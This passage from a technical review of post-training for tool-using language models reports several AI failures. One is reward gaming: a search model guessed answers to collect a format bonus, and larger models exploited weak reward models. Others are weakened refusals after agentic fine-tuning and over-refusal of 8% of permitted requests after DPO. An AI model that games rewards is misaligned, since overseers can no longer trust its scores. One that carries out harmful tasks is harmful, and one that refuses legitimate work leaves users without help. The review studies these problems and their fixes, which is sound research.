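Sun and colleagues recommend a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. They found that models behave less safely at the start of a session than after some routine tasks, so they have the agent complete several of these before it might face a harmful request. After 20 routine tasks, Qwen3-4B's rate of safe behaviour on their own benchmark rose from 44.1% to 72.5%, and its BFCL score was 65.5%. The fine-tuned model was safer, at 91.4% with no earlier tasks, but far less useful. The routine tasks have to stay in the conversation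 history, which makes every prompt longer.

### When tool training weakens refusals

Training a model on agentic tasks can also damage its alignment. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on harmless web tasks, then tested them on harmless and harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
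|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models carried out far more harmful tasks, but only Llama refused fewer. The other two had rarely refused before, so they probably carried out more mostly because they had become better at web tasks. The evidence that fine-tuning reduces refusals is stronger for code. After fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks, all three models refused fewer harmful ones. Llama's refusal rate fell from 15.2% to 2.6%, and the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model, fell from 19.9% to 3.2%.

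Fine-tuning on other kinds of data can also weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, but a much smaller loss when training preserved the internal structure behind refusals. According to *DataShield* (2026), a model fine-tuned on harmless data can still recognise harm but becomes more compliant in general. That fits what Hahm and colleagues saw in Llama, whose refusals on harmful web tasks had always begun with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, it gave much more probability to opening words that start carrying out the task.

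Their remedy is to begin the model's response with a short text. When every response began with "I can't", Llama refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They therefore had another model propose 100 openings and chose the one with the best combination of refusals and completed tasks. On average, the chosen openings raised refusals of harmful requests by 68.3% for web tasks and 44.6% for code, and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8%.

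Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect: Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that training instruction-tuned models to search made them less safe. Their repair needs only harmless training questions. Before training, they compare the original model's internal states for harmful and safe search queries, and take the average difference as a "harmful direction". During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes each new query, and the reward becomes

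r − λ max(0, s)

where r is the reward for the right answer, s measures how far the query points in the harmful direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Harmless questions can teach this because about 10% of the harmless queries from Qwen and 14% from Llama pointed slightly in the harmful direction, which was enough to produce a penalty. After 200 training steps, search safety was back to the level of the original models, with almost no loss of accuracy on questions and 0.3% more computing per step. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect, so the gain depends on using the harmful direction.

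Adding harmful examples to the training didn't improve on this. When the team used only harmful examples and the penalty, without rewarding right answers, the model either stopped searching or searched for the literal word "query". Yang and colleagues studied only search, and they tested the repair with the same method that had revealed the problem, so it may not hold up against other methods.

### Is there an alignment tax on tool use?

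An "alignment tax" is a loss of ability caused by training a model to behave as people want. The InstructGPT team reported one in 2022, when RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some pretraining into RLHF recovered much of the loss. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Yong Lin and colleagues found that an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters lost some of its pretrained abilities as it earned more reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between reward and retained abilities among the methods tested.

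Neither study measured tool calls, and current evidence doesn't show general damage of this kind to tool use. In Olmo 3, DPO on chat, safety and other general preferences slightly raised the BFCL scores at both model sizes. In four of the six comparisons above, Zeng and colleagues' DPO both reduced tool calls and improved accuracy.

The damage appears when the new data teaches a model to hold back, as in Yin and colleagues' DPO experiment. The largest drop, on BFCL, followed SFT on *AgentAlign* without preference tuning, so what the examples teach seems to matter more than whether the method is RLHF. A better test would apply RLHF with human preferences about safety to one model and measure its tool use before and after. Olmo 3 comes close, but its preferences came from models.

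## How do developers combine these stages, and what does each one add?

Developers of open models usually begin with SFT and then use reinforcement learning. They disagree about whether to train skills in sequence, all together, or in separate models merged later. Where they publish scores for each stage, reinforcement learning adds about 1 to 27 points on tests of agents and tool use. RLHF mainly improves open-ended answers.

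### Amazon's eight stages

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed public example from Amazon. The developers started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active for each token. They trained it in eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. They used mostly public data and commissioned no new human annotation.

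| Stage | What scores the attempts | Main test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nothing, the model copies examples | Instruction following (IFBench) | Not reported | 57.8 |
| Reasoning | A program checks the answer | Science questions (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | A program runs tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a judge model | Multi-turn conversations (Multi-Challenge) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
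| General agent | A program checks the final state | MCP-Atlas | 34.95 | 42.75 |
| Coding agent | A program runs tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | A judge model | Web research (BrowseComp) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | A reward model | Difficult chat requests (Arena-Hard) | 83.1 | 89.1 |

The team ordered the stages mostly by how easily the model could exploit each reward. Coding came early because its reward comes from running tests, which is hard to exploit. RLHF came last because a reward model that scores open-ended answers is much easier to exploit, and this order left the model the least training time to do so. Instruction following came early, even though a judge model scored it, because the model already did most of what the judge checked and could gain little reward by exploiting it. The team also put basic skills before advanced ones. Later stages can still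 undo earlier gains, since every stage changes the same weights.

The SFT data had 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, including Toucan. General-agent data made up 39.6% of the examples but only 14.2% of the tokens that counted towards the loss. That works out at about 1,100 of these tokens per example, compared with about 9,700 for the coding-agent data, whose trajectories are much longer. The share of examples therefore greatly overstates how much of the SFT went into general tool use.

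After SFT alone, the model scored 24 points higher on IFBench than the official GLM-4.5-Air release, which its developer had also trained with reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues report no tool scores for this stage, so it is unclear how much tool skill the model gained from the 3.6 million general-agent examples. They first report tool results three stages later, when the model scored 34.95 on MCP-Atlas, about the same as the official release's 35.9.

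The instruction-following stage produced the largest gain in the table, 24.7 points on multi-turn conversations. Its data included 14,000 single requests with several constraints and 13,000 conversations in which a model playing the user revised earlier requirements and added distractions. The model earned a reward only if it met every requirement. The travel assistant would face a similar task if a customer first ruled out morning flights and then changed the date twice. The team didn't test tool use before and after this stage, so it is not known whether the gain extends to tool calls.

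### Practice with tools and search

For the general-agent stage, Chang and colleagues began with 10,000 tasks on 1,000 synthetic servers. Each server has its own database and about 35 tools. The tools and data are invented, but the software really runs, so a call changes the database and a program can check the result. This avoids a weakness of tool data such as SimFC, where a language model only predicts what the software would return.

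The team removed tasks that no model had solved and tasks that the current model always or never solved, which left about 2,000. Training on these raised the MCP-Atlas score by 7.8 points and the score on Tau2-Retail, the retail part of τ²-Bench, from 74.0 to 83.8. MCP-Atlas uses real servers, so this is good evidence that practice on synthetic servers carries over to real ones. Scores on mathematics, science, code and instruction following held steady or rose slightly. The team didn't try SFT on the same tasks, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

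In the search stage, the model quickly learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, which included a small bonus for giving an answer in the required format. The model collected the bonus by guessing, without using any tools. Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. They also dropped the questions that the model could answer from memory, about a quarter of the set. A model could still make two pointless searches and then answer from memory, so the team reads trajectories to check for this.

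They also stopped dividing GRPO's advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, because their judge model gave partial credit and sometimes gave the same answer different scores. With the division, if one of 16 attempts scores higher than the other 15, which all score the same, its advantage is +3.75 whether it scored 1 point more or only 0.1. A small grading error therefore counts as much as a real success. The model did better without the division at every matched check on held-out questions.

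The whole stage added 3.0 points on BrowseComp, while turning off the scratchpad where the agent records its findings lowered one checkpoint's score by 10.7 points. For long searches, the software around the model may matter more than another stage of training.

### Why RLHF came last

Chang and colleagues intended the RLHF stage to make answers more concise, helpful and harmless, because answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming more useful. They used an existing open reward model and 75,815 prompts from a public conversation dataset. They excluded agentic and instruction-following prompts because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex requirements. This fits the earlier finding that general reward models often miss errors in tool calls.

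RLHF raised the model's win rate by 6 points on difficult chat requests and by 14 points on creative writing. Its effect on tool use is less clear. The SWE-bench score fell from 67.8 to 65.6 between the coding-agent stage and the finished model, which cancelled that stage's gain. The team didn't run this test after the search stage, so it can't tell whether search training or RLHF caused the drop. The drop is also only 11 of 500 tasks, so part of it may be noise. The MCP-Atlas score rose from 42.75 to 45.3 over the last three stages, so there is no sign of a general loss in tool use.

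The rest of the study has the same problem, because Chang and colleagues measured each stage mainly on the skills it was meant to improve and didn't run any one set of tests across all eight. They found that instruction-following training worked better after the reasoning stage than directly after SFT. But they didn't test other orders for most stages, and they say only that their order worked, not that it was the best.

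Final scores are also hard to compare. Rufus-Air scored 93.0 on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, compared with 32.7 for the official release. However, Rufus-Air's SFT data included a collection called AReaL-tau2-data, so the model had probably been trained on similar tasks. Changing the model that plays the customer can also change a τ²-Bench score by up to 23.7 points.

### Training specialists and merging them

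NVIDIA used a different design and ran the same tests after each step, which makes its results easier to follow. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained the model with SFT and then with one stage of reinforcement learning that mixed tool use, code, chat, safety and other tasks. As the number of tasks grew, each kind made up less of every batch and so had less influence. The team then trained more than ten specialist models and used them as teachers for the main one.

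This last step is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The main model attempts a task, and the specialist for that kind of task reads the attempt. Each token gets an advantage of

log( specialist's probability / main model's probability )

Suppose the main model gives the 19th a probability of 0.4 and the 20th a probability of 0.5, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.05. The main model's token gets +0.81 if it writes "19" and −2.30 if it writes "20". As in reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, but it gets a signal for every token rather than just one score at the end.

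| Test | After SFT | After mixed reinforcement learning | After first merge | After second merge | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service | 55.7 | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| BrowseComp | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

Mixed reinforcement learning added the most in customer service and web research, while merging added the most in professional work, where the model produces documents such as reports and spreadsheets.

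Some of the gain from merging comes from imitation, because the main model first had a short round of SFT on the specialists' kind of data. Without that round, it reached only 35.3 on GDPval and 33.0 on BrowseComp. NVIDIA's team suspects that the specialists couldn't give useful feedback on attempts very different from their own. *MOPD* (2026) avoids much of this problem by starting the main model and all the specialists from the same SFT checkpoint.

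Several other developers also merge specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) instead combines reasoning, agentic tasks and RLHF in a single reinforcement learning stage. Chang and colleagues' concern about exploitable rewards would apply to this design. NVIDIA's experience supports that concern, since its larger models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model used for chat. NVIDIA responded by training a larger reward model.

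Developers can also add tool data well before post-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) began adding agent trajectories when extending the model's context. Most were kept without checking whether the final answer was right, because its developers think even failed attempts can teach a model to explore, plan and recover from errors. The model was trained on the correct ones again at the end. APIGen's models, however, got worse when their training data included examples that had failed a check. The two results may not conflict, because a long attempt with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps, whereas an APIGen example is little more than the call itself.

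### One skill at a time, or all together?

The best test of Rufus-Air's step-by-step approach comes from *Jais 3* (2026), which adapts the K2-Horizon models to Arabic and used no tool tasks in its reinforcement learning. Its developers trained two copies of a 3.7-billion-parameter model on instruction following, mathematics, code and two Arabic language skills. They trained one copy on a mixture of all five skills throughout and the other on one skill at a time, starting with instruction following. Both copies received the same amount of training in each skill and the same number of updates.

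Both copies improved at following instructions, but the one trained in sequence lost about 13 points on GSM8K within its first 120 updates. Later training on mathematics recovered little of this loss, and that copy finished 6 to 11 points below its starting level on short mathematics problems. The mixed copy kept or improved its scores. Both copies improved on harder competition problems, the mixed one by about 25 points and the other by about 10.

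Rufus-Air had no such collapse. Its instruction-following stage lowered one mathematics score by 1.2 points and raised its science score by 3.2. It may have avoided the collapse because it is a much larger model, or because it had already had reasoning and coding stages. The *Jais 3* team tested only one order and ran each version once, so the experiment doesn't prove that training in sequence is worse, but it is a reason to test old skills after every stage.

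### Adding compliance to the reward

ToolRLA, the system for financial advisers described earlier, combines the stages for one company with a fixed set of tools. It serves more than 80 advisers, who make over 1,200 requests a day, and has 15 basic tools and five that combine several calls. Liu trained Qwen3-14B with SFT on 4,200 trajectories, then GRPO, then DPO. The table shows results on 500 of the company's own requests.

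| Training | Tasks completed | Tool error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 55% |
| SFT | 68% | 38% |
| SFT, then GRPO with a success-or-failure reward | 82% | 21% |
| SFT, then GRPO with correctness scores added together | 80% | 22% |
| SFT, then GRPO with correctness scores multiplied | 88% | 15% |
| The same, then DPO | 91% | 14% |

SFT added 28 points and GRPO another 20. The more detailed reward helped only when Liu multiplied the scores for tool names, required tools and arguments. Summing them worked no better than a simple success-or-failure reward.

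The reward also depends on regulatory compliance. An attempt can earn up to 3 points for format, correctness and efficiency, but it loses 10 if it breaks a rule, for example by guaranteeing a return on an investment. An attempt that earns all 3 points but breaks a rule therefore scores −7, which is lower than the score for a useless attempt that breaks none.

Such a large penalty can weaken what the model learns from the other attempts in a group. Suppose three of eight attempts score 3 and five score 0. Each failure gets an advantage of −0.77. If one of the five also breaks a rule and scores −10, its advantage is −2.48, but the other four failures get +0.03. The model learns to avoid the violation, but the update no longer discourages the ordinary mistakes. In Liu's system, this probably matters little after early training, when fewer than 3% of attempts trigger the penalty.

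For the DPO stage, two compliance officers compared answers to sensitive requests, producing 2,038 preference pairs. At first, DPO made the model refuse 8% of requests unnecessarily. Adding about 300 pairs that favoured a helpful answer over an overcautious one and raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut this to 1.5%.

The full system broke rules in 0.8% of cases, compared with 10.5% after SFT alone and about 6% with the two weaker versions of GRPO. Liu gives no rate for the best version of GRPO without DPO, so DPO's contribution to this drop is uncertain. Task completion also rose from 88% to 91%, which Liu attributes to DPO in one place and to three months of retraining on difficult requests in another.

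After three stages of training, the most common mistake was a wrong argument value, which occurred in 39% of 200 remaining failures. Most of these values were badly formatted IDs or dates, and the software could often catch these mistakes before running the call. Another 26% of the failures left out a necessary call.

### A worked choice for two teams

Suppose two travel businesses start with the same open model, which has already had general post-training. The first has the three booking tools described earlier and rarely changes them. It writes 200 test requests, each with a known correct result, and the model fails 60 of them:

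- In 26, it uses the wrong booking number or date.
- In 18, it changes a booking without asking for a missing detail.
- In 12, it gives up after an error.
- In 4, it promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

This team has good reason to train the model on its own tools, because the training will stay useful. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Improve the prompt and tool descriptions.** This costs almost nothing and, as with Qwen3-4B on BFCL, can help a great deal. The software should also check dates and booking numbers, and refuse to issue a refund until the customer confirms it.
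2. **Use SFT on a few thousand trajectories.** The team should run each one against a copy of the booking system. LoRA is a sensible default, since it did better than full fine-tuning in the controlled comparison. This step should help most with the 26 wrong values. The examples should include incomplete requests and requests that need no tool.
3. **Add GRPO if the model still gives up after errors.** The reward can come from the final state of the copied system. The team should leave out tasks that the model always or never solves.
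4. **Finish with DPO.** Pairs built from complete and incomplete versions of the same request can teach the model when to ask. Staff can judge a smaller set of pairs for wording about refunds.

After each step, the team should rerun all 200 requests, including those the step wasn't meant to improve. A gain of two percentage points is only four requests and could easily be chance. If SFT fixes most of the failures, GRPO may not be worth the effort of building a booking system that resets for every attempt.

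The second business is a marketplace that connects to new airlines and hotels every week. Training on its current tools would be much less useful. Retraining every week might take little computing, but it would require new examples and tests each time.

It should choose a model that already handles unfamiliar tools well and keep every tool description in the prompt. It should focus mostly on writing clear descriptions, creating a few test requests for each new tool, and automatically checking that the descriptions still match the software. Those checks help prevent failures like the one in Liu's system, where the accuracy score used for training fell to zero for two days after someone renamed a field in the company's software.

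If the second team does train, it should teach the model habits that apply to any tool, such as asking for missing details and recovering from errors. The training data should cover many synthetic servers, as in Rufus-Air, with masked names and varied formats so that the model has to read the descriptions. The team should test the model on tools kept entirely out of training, because next week's tools will be just as unfamiliar. New tools that move money should require the customer's confirmation from the first day, however well the model does in the tests.
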